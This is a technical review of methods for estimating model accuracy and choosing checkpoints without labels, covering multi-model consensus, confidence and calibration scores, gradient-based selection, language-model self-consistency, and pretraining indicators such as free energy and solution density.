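A panel of models can replace a single judge. The most common answer to each question becomes the consensus, and the models are ranked by how often they match it. Chang and colleagues chose among checkpoints of one training run with a majority rule that works the same way.

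In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested consensus on a task with known answers. They showed eye charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat interfaces, each in a fast and a slower "thinking" mode. Six charts contained 61 copies of the letter E, and the models had to report whether each E pointed left, right, up or down. On four of these charts, every E pointed the same way.

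Across the eight settings, agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy, and the two percentages were also close. GPT in fast mode had the highest accuracy, at 97.0%, and matched the consensus on 97.2% of the letters. Grok in fast mode had an accuracy of 64.1% and matched the consensus on 67.7%. Gemini in fast mode had the lowest accuracy, at 43.0%, and matched the consensus on 44.2%.

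This is a striking result, but the test was favourable to consensus. Each setting's own votes counted towards the consensus used to judge it, which Wasif and colleagues say slightly inflates the match. The eight settings came from only four model families, and their accuracies were spread over 54 points, which made them easy to rank. The two best settings were only 0.4 points apart, so the correlation is little evidence of whether consensus could choose between them.

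Consensus also worked because the models often made different mistakes. In fast mode, all four gave the same answer for only 31.8% of the letters. When Claude was wrong, it usually answered "down", whereas Grok's and Gemini's wrong answers in fast mode were mostly "right". When wrong votes are split between several answers, the correct answer can still get the most votes without a majority.

Models from different developers still shared some mistakes. On the chart where every E pointed up, both Claude and Gemini scored 0% in fast mode. Without GPT, the panel would have had six settings, and only Grok's two read most of that chart correctly.

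On the chart where every E pointed right, all settings scored between 88% and 100%, and the consensus was correct. But a model that answers "right" whenever it is unsure would also score well there, so agreement on that chart is weak evidence that the models can see which way the letters point. If several models shared this bias, their consensus could be wrong on other charts.

A model's agreement with itself is even less informative. On the charts with a single direction, Gemini in fast mode gave all the letters the same direction in 96% of trials, even though it was the least accurate setting.

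### When the best model is outvoted

Scoring models by how often they agree with the majority penalises a model for being right when most of the others are wrong. Suppose five models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Models B, C, D and E make the same 15 mistakes, and each makes five more that no other model makes. Model A makes only five mistakes, all on questions that the others answer correctly. Model A therefore answers 95 questions correctly but agrees with the majority on only 80, while each of the other models answers 80 correctly and agrees with the majority on 95.

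| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Estimate assuming independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 78% |
| B, C, D and E | 80% | 95% | 95% |

The majority answer is wrong on the 15 shared questions, so A loses 15 points for answering them correctly and the others gain 15 for getting them wrong. The formula for independent errors also ranks A last. The estimated accuracies fit all ten pairwise agreements exactly, so the check for related errors would miss them. Weighting the votes by estimated accuracy would only give the four weaker models more influence.

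Scoring models by how much they agree with each other penalizes a new model for solving problems its predecessors all get wrong. Agreement is therefore safer for finding weak models, whose unusual answers are mostly mistakes, than for deciding which of the strongest models is best.

A few labels can settle such a case, particularly if the user chooses questions where the models disagree. A and B disagree on 25 questions, and B is right on only five of them. Labelling any 11 of the 25 would show A ahead.

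*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes SSME, a method for evaluating classifiers with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The researchers think the predictions of modern classifiers are likely to be correlated, so SSME estimates how the probabilities reported by all the models are jointly distributed within each class, rather than assuming independence. The labelled examples show which pattern of probabilities belongs to which class, and the unlabelled ones make the estimate of each pattern more precise. SSME then estimates the probability of each class for every unlabelled input and scores the models against these probabilities.

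With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five two-way tasks, including hospital records and toxic comments, compared with 3.4 points for the closest competing method. Compared with using the labelled examples alone, SSME reduced the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. On two tasks with classifiers built from language models, it reduced the error by an average factor of 2.3 across several measures of performance, compared with 1.3 for an accuracy-weighted majority vote. In all these tests, the labelled examples came from the same source as the unlabelled ones, so a user with data from a new hospital would need to label a few of that hospital's records.

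## What do a model's own confidence and gradients reveal?

Measuring agreement requires at least two models, but a user with only one classifier can look at the probabilities it assigns to its answers. If a classifier assigns a picture an 80% probability of showing a cat, 15% a dog and 5% a fox, it answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.8.

### Average confidence and calibration

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence over the unlabelled inputs. If the confidences on four pictures are 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, the estimate is 75%.

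This estimate is correct if the model's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on data unlike their training data. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence overestimated the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers on new kinds of images. Assuming instead that accuracy would be the same as on ImageNet gave an average error of 23 percentage points on naturally collected variants of the dataset.

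Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence by dividing the network's raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the top answer. Choosing the constant requires labelled data, normally from the original source. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that temperature scaling reduced the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 points on natural variants of ImageNet, and from 33.5 to 12.8 points on satellite images. The remaining errors are large partly because a constant that suits the old data may not suit the new data.

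### Two corrections that use labelled source data

Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences, which starts from the known accuracy on the original data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old confidence − new confidence)

Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, counts low-confidence answers instead:

1. Run the classifier on labelled examples from the original source that it did not train on, and measure its error. Suppose 10% of its answers are wrong.
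2. Find the confidence threshold below which 10% of these examples fall. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled inputs and count how many fall below the same threshold. Suppose 25% do.
4. Predict an error of 25%, and therefore an accuracy of 75%.

The three methods can give very different estimates for the same outputs. In this example, if average confidence is 95% on the old data and 88% on the new, the estimated accuracy is 88% using average confidence, 83% using the difference of confidences, and 75% using the threshold.

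The next table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are sets of broad classes built from ImageNet. "New subgroups" means the test images show kinds of object missing from the training images of the same class, such as other breeds of dog.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
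|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.46 | 10.14 | 3.95 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.87 | 29.31 | 20.12 |

The threshold gives the best estimate in every row, but an error of 14 or 20 points is too large for most decisions. Replacing confidence with entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all classes, reduced the error to 0.80 points on the natural ImageNet variants and 11.39 on the new Living-17 subgroups, but increased it to 4.89 on the artificial distortions.

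### How a threshold can count errors without finding them

The estimate is correct if the number of answers below the threshold equals the number of errors, even if some of those answers are right. Garg and colleagues prove that the method is exact in a simple artificial setting, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a classifier adds up two pieces of evidence for the correct animal in a picture. The animal's shape contributes a number drawn uniformly between 1 and 11. The background adds 3 if it suits the animal and subtracts 3 if it is misleading. The classifier is right when the total is positive, and its confidence grows as the total gets further from zero.

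With a suitable background, the total is at least 4, so the answer is always right. With a misleading one, the total lies between −2 and 8. It is negative for 20% of these pictures, which makes the answer wrong, and between −1 and 1 for 20%. Selecting the pictures whose total is within 1 of zero therefore gives as many pictures as there are errors, although only half of the selected pictures are errors. If the share of misleading backgrounds rises from 10% to 60%, the error rate and the share of selected pictures both rise from 2% to 12%.

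The method fails if the shape evidence also becomes weaker. If this evidence lies between 1 and 3.5 in the new pictures, then among those with misleading backgrounds, the classifier gets 80% wrong but only 60% fall below the threshold. When 60% of all pictures have misleading backgrounds, the true accuracy is 52% and the estimate is 64%.

### Adding the spread of predictions

Faced with unfamiliar data, a classifier may confidently assign most inputs to a few classes. Average confidence cannot detect this. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, therefore proposed a score that also reflects how widely the predictions spread over the classes. It uses the prediction matrix, which has one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes, and contains the predicted probabilities. The nuclear norm is the sum of this matrix's singular values, and dividing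 it by its largest possible value gives a score of at most 1:

score = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / √(min(n, k) · n)

The table compares this score with two simpler ones for four inputs and two classes, A and B. The entropy in the third column is calculated from the average prediction and is high when the classes receive equal shares.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Entropy of the average | Nuclear-norm score |
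|---|---|---|---|
| Two certainly A, two certainly B | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| All four certainly A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class every time | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Only the nuclear norm distinguishes all three cases.

The score can be converted to an accuracy estimate by distorting labelled test images in many ways, measuring score and accuracy on each distorted set, and fitting a line. Across 95 such sets of bird photographs, the score explained 99% of the variation in a ResNet-101's accuracy, compared with 35% for thresholded confidence. Averaged over six ImageNet classifiers, the figures were much closer, at 98% and 92%.

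These results concern one model on many datasets, whereas someone choosing a checkpoint has many models and one dataset. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested this second case with up to 270 models. The next table gives average rank correlations with true performance. WILDS is a benchmark of changes in data that occur in practice, and its column also includes DomainNet, which contains images in different styles.

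| Score | ImageNet variants | CIFAR-10 variants | WILDS and DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 |
| Nuclear-norm score | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 |

The nuclear norm is the most dependable of the five. On tissue images from a new hospital, its correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.11 for thresholded confidence. The high values for thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences on ImageNet may partly reflect each model's labelled accuracy on the original images, which both methods use. That accuracy alone may rank the models well on similar images, but the comparison does not include it as a baseline.

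Scores based on spread work less well when some classes are much more common than others. If all four inputs in the small example belong to class A, a perfect classifier produces the second row and scores only 0.71. On wildlife-camera pictures, where the classes are very uneven, the entropy of the average prediction had a correlation of −0.42 with performance. The nuclear norm's correlation was still 0.88, but average confidence did better, at 0.91. In a separate test with one vision transformer, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one.

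### The same inputs with different correct labels

No refinement can make these scores work for every change in the data. Garg and colleagues prove that determining a model's accuracy on a new source from labelled old data and unlabelled new data requires an assumption about what changed.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease from a blood test, predicting "sick" for a high result and "healthy" for a low one. Of 200 patients at the first clinic, 120 have a high result, and 90 of these are sick. The other 80 have a low result, and 70 of these are healthy. The classifier is right for 160 patients, or 80%.

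A second clinic has 200 patients without diagnoses, 168 with a high result and 32 with a low one. Two explanations fit these counts:

| What changed | Sick, high result | Healthy, low result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients have the disease, which affects the test as before | 162 of 168 | 14 of 32 | 88% |
| More patients have a high result, which means the same as before | 126 of 168 | 28 of 32 | 77% |

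In the first case, 180 patients are sick and 20 are healthy. As at the first clinic, 90% of the sick patients have a high result and 70% of the healthy patients have a low result. In the second case, 75% of patients with a high result are sick and 87.5% of those with a low result are healthy, which also matches the first clinic.

The inputs and the classifier's answers, features and confidence are identical in both cases. A classifier calibrated at the first clinic would have a confidence of 0.75 for high results and 0.875 for low ones. Both average confidence and the difference of confidences would predict an accuracy of 77%, which is right in the second case and 11 points too low in the first. A method designed for the first case would predict 88% and be wrong in the second.

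Garg and colleagues also show that estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible one. Someone who could estimate any classifier's accuracy could change its answer for one kind of input, see whether its accuracy rose, and so learn the best answer for that input.

Each method avoids this problem by making an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm:

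| Method | What must hold on the new data |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy, as calibration guarantees |
| Difference of confidences | The model is overconfident by the same amount as on the old data |
| Thresholded confidence | The share of inputs below the old threshold equals the error rate |
| Nuclear norm, for an accuracy estimate | The line fitted to distorted images still applies, and no class is far more common than the others |

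A few labels can show which explanation is right. Among the second clinic's patients with a low result, 18 of 32 are sick in the first case but only 4 of 32 in the second, so diagnosing ten of them would probably be enough to tell the two cases apart. Shanmugam and colleagues' method, which combines a few labels with unlabelled data, can estimate a classifier's calibration error as well as its accuracy.

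### Selecting a checkpoint by one gradient

A gradient gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that would reduce the loss fastest. In January 2026, Wu and Summa (2026), in *No Validation, No Problem*, proposed choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gradient in its classifier head, the last layer, which turns features into class scores. The measurement takes one batch of examples and leaves the weights unchanged:

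g = (1/B)(P − Y)Zᵀ

Here B is the number of examples, and each column of Z contains one example's features. The matching column of P contains that example's predicted probabilities, and the matching column of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The score is the Frobenius norm of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose the batch is a single image with a feature vector of length 10, and there are two classes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the entries of P − Y are −0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 1.41. If the probability is 0.6, the score is 5.66. A smaller gradient therefore tends to mean that the network gives the correct answers more probability.

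The formula contains Y, so the classification version needs correct labels. It takes them from a training batch, so it needs no validation data. Wu and Summa acknowledge the need for labels in their discussion, although they also describe the method as label-free at selection time.

The score also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling the features and halving the head's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles the gradient. Wu and Summa offer two corrections, dividing by the size of the features or by the size of the head. Dividing by the size of the features cancels this effect exactly, but dividing by the size of the head makes the score four times as large, because the gradient doubles while the divisor halves. They nevertheless find dividing by the size of the head more stable for ResNets.

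For 25 ImageNet classifiers, the reported correlation between gradient size and validation accuracy averages −0.845. The paper defines this as a correlation over the course of training, where accuracy usually rises as the loss and its gradients fall, so it is weak evidence that gradient size can be used to compare different models. In a mixed pool of architectures, the rank correlation was only −0.08. Among five ResNets it was −0.90, but ranking them by depth might have worked equally well.

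Wu and Summa choose the checkpoint with the lowest smoothed score within a window at the end of training. With the same settings for seven architectures, the chosen checkpoint was on average 4.24 points less accurate than the best one in the window. Separate settings for each architecture reduced this gap to 1.12 points, but finding them requires known accuracies. The main classification results do not show how much accuracy would have been lost by keeping the last checkpoint, so the method's benefit is unclear.

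The strongest correlation was in segmentation, where gradient size and quality had a rank correlation of −0.98 across 12 models. These gradients came from validation images and their labels, so someone with the same data could have measured quality directly. The method needs no human labels for diffusion models, because they learn to remove noise that the developer has added. However, larger gradients went with better generated images in diffusion models, the reverse of the segmentation result.

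### Does a language model agree with itself?

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. The answers should vary more when the model is unsure. Self-consistency improves answers by sampling several and taking the most common one, and the share of samples that match it can also act as a confidence score.

A model's agreement with itself is only loosely related to its accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Ding that collected 265,000 answers. The rank correlation between this agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1's answers agreed the most, yet on hard science questions where more than 80% of them matched, it was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from the position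 of the answer options, since shuffling them lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Ding did not record the exact model versions, so the 48% figure is less certain than the large sample suggests.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 15 times with some randomness and once without. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If two large models make few varying errors, the difference in their accuracy may come mostly from errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal.

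The team used AUROC to measure how well a score detects errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how varied the groups are, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can fall below chance because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary.

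Other models often do not make these errors. Llama3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. A second model can therefore provide evidence that is not available from sampling the first model more times.

Rephrasing a question can expose errors that repetition misses. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports that models contradict themselves when the order of two items in a question changes. If a model answers that event A came before event B, and later that B came before A, at least one answer is wrong. If it contradicts itself on 20 of 100 such pairs, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its error is at least 10%. This bound needs no labels and no assumption about the data, but the true error can be higher, because a model can give compatible answers that are all false.

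There is less evidence that consistency helps to choose between language models. Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, compared the labels each language model gave to texts with those of a small helper model that used labels for 5% of the data. They counted a text as consistent if the language model gave it the same label as the helper did, both with and without the helper's label in the prompt. The model with the highest ratio of consistent to inconsistent texts was the most accurate of four on six of ten datasets, and was up to 7.83 points behind the best model on the others. But that model was Google Gemini every time, so always picking Gemini would have done equally well.

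### Confidence after further training

Training after pretraining can change how a language model's confidence relates to its accuracy. In studies summarised by Althoubi, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning step by step raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, and Saha and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made a model's possible next steps less varied. A checkpoint's answers may therefore agree with each other more after such training, even on questions it still gets wrong, so agreement could be a misleading way to compare checkpoints from before and after the training.

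Althoubi's own experiment separates the effect of reasoning from that of training. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi asked two sizes of Qwen3 each question eight times in both modes, on five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. For example, if five wrong answers are 7, 7, 7, 9 and 12, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the rate is 0.3.

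Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the measure rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning, so part of the increase could have come from comparing different questions. But the result also held in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which the models made errors both with and without reasoning.

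Reasoning still improved the models, cutting the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors were harder to recognise from how much the answers varied. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer when the model did not reason but a wrong one when it did. A confidence threshold chosen in one mode could therefore favour wrong answers in the other.

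## Can label-free scores find the checkpoint that will fine-tune best?

Most people who adopt a pretrained checkpoint fine-tune it first, so they need to know how well it will perform afterwards. They usually have labels for their task, because fine-tuning normally requires them. A label-free score matters more to developers who pretrain models, since they often have to choose a recipe or checkpoint before anyone knows what the tasks will be. Such a score could also save users with many candidates from fine-tuning them all.

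### Why the lowest loss need not adapt best

Pretraining loss is measured before fine-tuning changes a checkpoint's weights. Suppose checkpoint A has a loss of 2.00 on general text and checkpoint B has a loss of 2.05. If fine-tuning on the same task raises A's loss on general text to 2.30 and B's to 2.15, B ends with the lower loss because it forgot less.

One possible reason is that B lies in a flatter minimum, where the loss rises less when the weights move. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes three ways of steering pretraining towards flatter minima, one of which is a larger learning rate. These methods improved results after further training and reduced forgetting by up to 80% in language models with 20 to 150 million parameters. A short extra training phase of this kind reduced forgetting by 31% in an existing OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters.

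Measuring flatness requires only text. In one test, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* adds noise to each layer, with a norm between 0.9% and 2.5% of the norm of the layer's weights, and measures how far performance falls. Random noise gives an average over all directions, but fine-tuning may move the weights in an unusual direction.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, can also lead a model with lower pretraining loss to fine-tune worse. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared the widely used AdamW with the newer Muon in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon consistently reached lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models offered a better trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting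 the pretraining text. For fine-tuning on mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in models with 30 million parameters, and at only 10 in models with 600 million. For comparison, OLMo-1B's 3 trillion training tokens amount to about 3,000 per parameter.

Li, Gai and colleagues link this reversal to the margin-to-spread ratio. The margin is the logit (raw score before softmax) of the correct next token minus the average logit of the wrong ones, and the spread is the standard deviation of the wrong ones' logits. If the correct token has a logit of 6 and three wrong ones have 1, 2 and 3, the ratio is 4.9. If the wrong ones have −1, 2 and 5, the margin is still 4 but the ratio is 1.6, and a small disturbance could give a wrong token the highest logit.

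Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets, and models trained with AdamW had the higher ratio at large ones, which matches the fine-tuning results. The ratio needs no labels beyond the text itself, so it is a plausible label-free score. But a comparison of two optimizers does not show that the ratio can be used to choose between checkpoints of one run.

A higher effective rank doesn't clearly mean that a checkpoint will fine-tune better, either. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that longer pretraining raised effective rank but also made a model's behaviour more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

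### Fifty language models of the same size

Loss predicts fine-tuning results fairly well when models differ greatly in size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also works when size is fixed. They made 50 versions of a language model with 1 billion parameters by pretraining it on another 100 billion tokens, each time with a different objective, mix of sources or way of filtering the text. They then fine-tuned all 50 on commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

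The 50 models form 1,225 pairs. The table shows how often each score, computed before fine-tuning, picked the model that did better afterwards.

| Score | Commonsense | With documents | From memory | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% | No |
| Perplexity on hidden spans | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% | No |
| Few-shot accuracy, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% | Yes |
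| Few-shot accuracy, with documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% | Yes |
| Few-shot accuracy, from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% | Yes |

Choosing the model with the lower ordinary perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was wrong for 62% to 67% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Choosing the model with the higher perplexity would have been right that often, but nobody could have known to do that without fine-tuning some of the models first.

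The mix of training objectives probably explains much of this failure. Some versions trained only on predicting the next token, while others trained wholly or partly on restoring missing spans of text. Next-token perplexity favours the first group because it measures the objective they trained on, yet earlier work had found that span training helps with fine-tuning. The result is therefore strong evidence against using loss to compare models with different objectives, but weaker evidence against using it to compare checkpoints from a single recipe.

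Perplexity on hidden spans is the only label-free score in the table that beats chance. The few-shot scores measure accuracy on the test questions of the target datasets, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues call them unsupervised because nothing is fitted to fine-tuning results, but computing them requires the correct answers.

The team also trained a predictor, made of decision trees, that combines all five scores. It was right on 75.3% of commonsense pairs, 72.7% of pairs with documents and 75.3% of pairs from memory. Training it required the fine-tuned performance of 30 of the 50 models, and the team tested it on pairs from the other 20. A predictor trained on one kind of task lost at most about five points on another, so a developer could reuse old results to some extent.

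Its accuracy was close to 50% for the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps between the two models and about 90% for the fifth with the largest. Its top seven or eight models always included the best one, so it is more useful for reducing the number of fine-tuning runs than for choosing a single model.

### Loss and curvature in chemical language models

Researchers pretrain chemical language models on molecules written as strings of symbols, then fine-tune them to predict properties such as activity against HIV. Labels for these properties are expensive because they often come from laboratory experiments. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) tested whether pretraining loss tracks performance on 36 property-prediction tasks.

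Lower loss usually went with better results across models of different sizes, but not within a single training run. The researchers saved a model with 4.9 million parameters every quarter of an epoch over four epochs and evaluated all 17 checkpoints, including the untrained one. The loss kept falling, but average performance after fine-tuning levelled off early, and linear-probe results tended to get worse. Performance peaked before the end of the first epoch. On 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with lower loss tended to have worse linear-probe results.

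Two alternatives did little better. One was the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the pretraining loss along every weight, so a small value indicates a flat minimum. Hong Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that the trace tracked later performance in ordinary language models. In the chemical model it fell almost steadily along with the loss, so choosing the checkpoint with the smallest trace would mostly have meant keeping the last one. The trace's correlation with fine-tuned performance ranged from negative to positive across tasks. This is hard to avoid with any score that has one value per checkpoint, because performance on different tasks can peak at different times.

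The other alternative, the PGM distance, measures how far the gradients of the pretraining objective point away from those of the target task, so it needs target labels. Even so, it followed nearly the same path for every task and was only weakly related to linear-probe performance. It assumes that pretraining moves the weights roughly toward a good solution for the task. Sagawa and Kojima found instead that fine-tuned models stayed close to the checkpoint they started from, and that their positions varied with the checkpoint and the task. They recommend evaluating candidates on a small labelled set from the target task.

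### Counting good weights near a checkpoint

Since fine-tuning often ends close to where it began, a checkpoint should adapt well if many nearby settings of the weights are good at the new task. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, turn this idea into a score called the downstream free energy:

F = −ln ∫ exp(−m K(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral covers all weights w within a fixed distance of the checkpoint, with the final layer held constant. K(w) is the expected loss on the new task beyond that of a perfect model, m is the number of examples in the new task, and φ(w) is a prior, which sets how much each w counts before any data. Weights with a small K add a lot to the integral, so a low F is better. Wilson and colleagues compute a different free energy from a final layer's eigenvalues, without using data or neighbouring weights.

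An invented example shows which checkpoints score well under the formula. Near checkpoint A, 1% of weight settings have a loss of 0, while near checkpoint B, 50% have a loss of 0.05. All other settings near either checkpoint have a loss of 1, and the prior is uniform.

| Checkpoint | F with 20 examples | F with 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: few excellent neighbours | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| B: many good neighbours | 1.7 | 10.7 |

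With 20 examples, B has the lower free energy because its good weights are easier to find. With 200, A's is lower because the data are sufficient to identify its rare excellent weights. The best checkpoint can therefore depend on how much fine-tuning data the user has.

For large m, the free energy is approximately

F ≈ m K_task + λ_task ln m

Here K_task is the lowest loss on the new task anywhere in the neighbourhood. The local learning coefficient, λ_task, describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the limit on the loss tightens. Halving the permitted excess loss divides this volume by roughly 2^(λ_task), so a low λ_task means good weights take up more of the neighbourhood.

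### Replacing the new task with pretraining data

A developer who does not know the new task cannot compute K_task or λ_task. Munn and Wei replace them with the same quantities for the pretraining data, using this inequality:

K_task + λ_task (ln m)/m ≤ M K_pre + D + λ_pre (ln m)/m

M is the largest factor by which any combination of input and answer is more common in the new task than in pretraining. If one combination makes up 0.1% of the pretraining data and 10% of the new data, M is at least 100. D measures how much the correct answers to the same inputs differ between pretraining and the new task. D does not depend on the checkpoint, so a developer comparing checkpoints can ignore it and look for the one with the lowest M K_pre + λ_pre (ln m)/m.

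The inequality assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum of the pretraining test loss, that λ_task is no larger than λ_pre, and that M is finite. If the new task contains something that never occurs in pretraining, M is infinite and the bound gives no information. Munn and Wei give the example of pretraining on horses and fine-tuning on cars.

The inequality can also fail as stated, because multiplying an average by M gives a safe upper limit only if none of the average's terms are negative, and here some can be. Suppose two answers are equally common in pretraining, the new task always has the first answer, and the network's design prevents it from giving that answer a probability above 40%. K_pre is then 0.02, M is 2 and D is 0.69. If the two values of λ are equal, the inequality limits K_task to 0.73, but K_task is 0.92. The problem disappears if the network matches the pretraining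 data exactly.

If we take the bound as a guide, it shows when a checkpoint with a higher pretraining loss should be the better choice. Suppose B's loss is 0.01 higher than A's but its λ is 50 lower. When M is 10, B has the better score for tasks with fewer than about 4,200 examples. When M is 100, B has the better score only for tasks with fewer than about 280. Pretraining loss should therefore count for more when the new task is less like the pretraining data.

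### Testing the pretraining free energy

Munn and Wei estimate the free energy by sampling many settings of the weights near the checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and averaging the pretraining loss over the samples. They sample using ordinary gradient steps with noise added. The estimate requires nothing from the new task, but it requires the pretraining data, which users of public checkpoints rarely have. For a supervised classifier, that data includes the pretraining labels.

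They pretrained ResNet-18 classifiers on 64 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on 20 others. In one test, the network learned all 20 classes from 480 images each. In the other, it learned five classes from five images each, and they averaged the accuracy over 100 such tasks. They used a smaller learning rate for the backbone than for the new final layer, so the backbone's weights stayed near the checkpoint.

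Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum lowered the free energy and raised accuracy after fine-tuning. The training loss often fell to about the same value in every run, so it could not be used to rank them. The next table compares the free energy with two older scores. Geometric complexity measures how sharply the network's outputs change with its inputs, and neural collapse measures how tightly the features of each class cluster together. Each cell gives a score's Pearson correlation with accuracy, which should be negative.

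| Score on pretraining data | 20 classes | Five classes, five images each |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |

The free energy clearly outperforms the alternatives when there are few images, where, in theory, λ should matter most. Tests on another image dataset and with a VGG network gave similar results.

However, the theory does not explain this success, because the pretraining classes and the new classes do not overlap, which makes M infinite, as in the example of horses and cars. The team also varied the settings known to lower the free energy, so a high learning rate might improve fine-tuning for some other reason and lower the free energy as a side effect. Batch size has a similar side effect on effective rank in language models. Measuring the correlation while holding these settings fixed would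 help to separate the two explanations.

Munn and Wei acknowledge further limits. Like weight norms, the free energy of a pure ReLU network can change when its weights are rescaled, although normalisation layers and weight decay make this less of a concern in practice. Their proof connects the free energy to test performance only for Bayesian fine-tuning, which averages over many settings of the weights and which few developers use. The sampling is also hard to do on models with tens of billions of parameters.

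### Solution density

A more direct way to count good neighbours is to add random noise to the weights many times and see how often performance improves. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, call the result solution density. If s is the model's score on a task, θ its weights and ε the noise, the density for a margin d is

δ(d) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + d

For example, if a model solves 60% of a set of problems and 120 of 1,000 noisy copies solve at least 65%, the solution density for a margin of 5 points is 0.12. Gan and Isola added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the density rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved copies were specialists, which did better on one task and worse on others.

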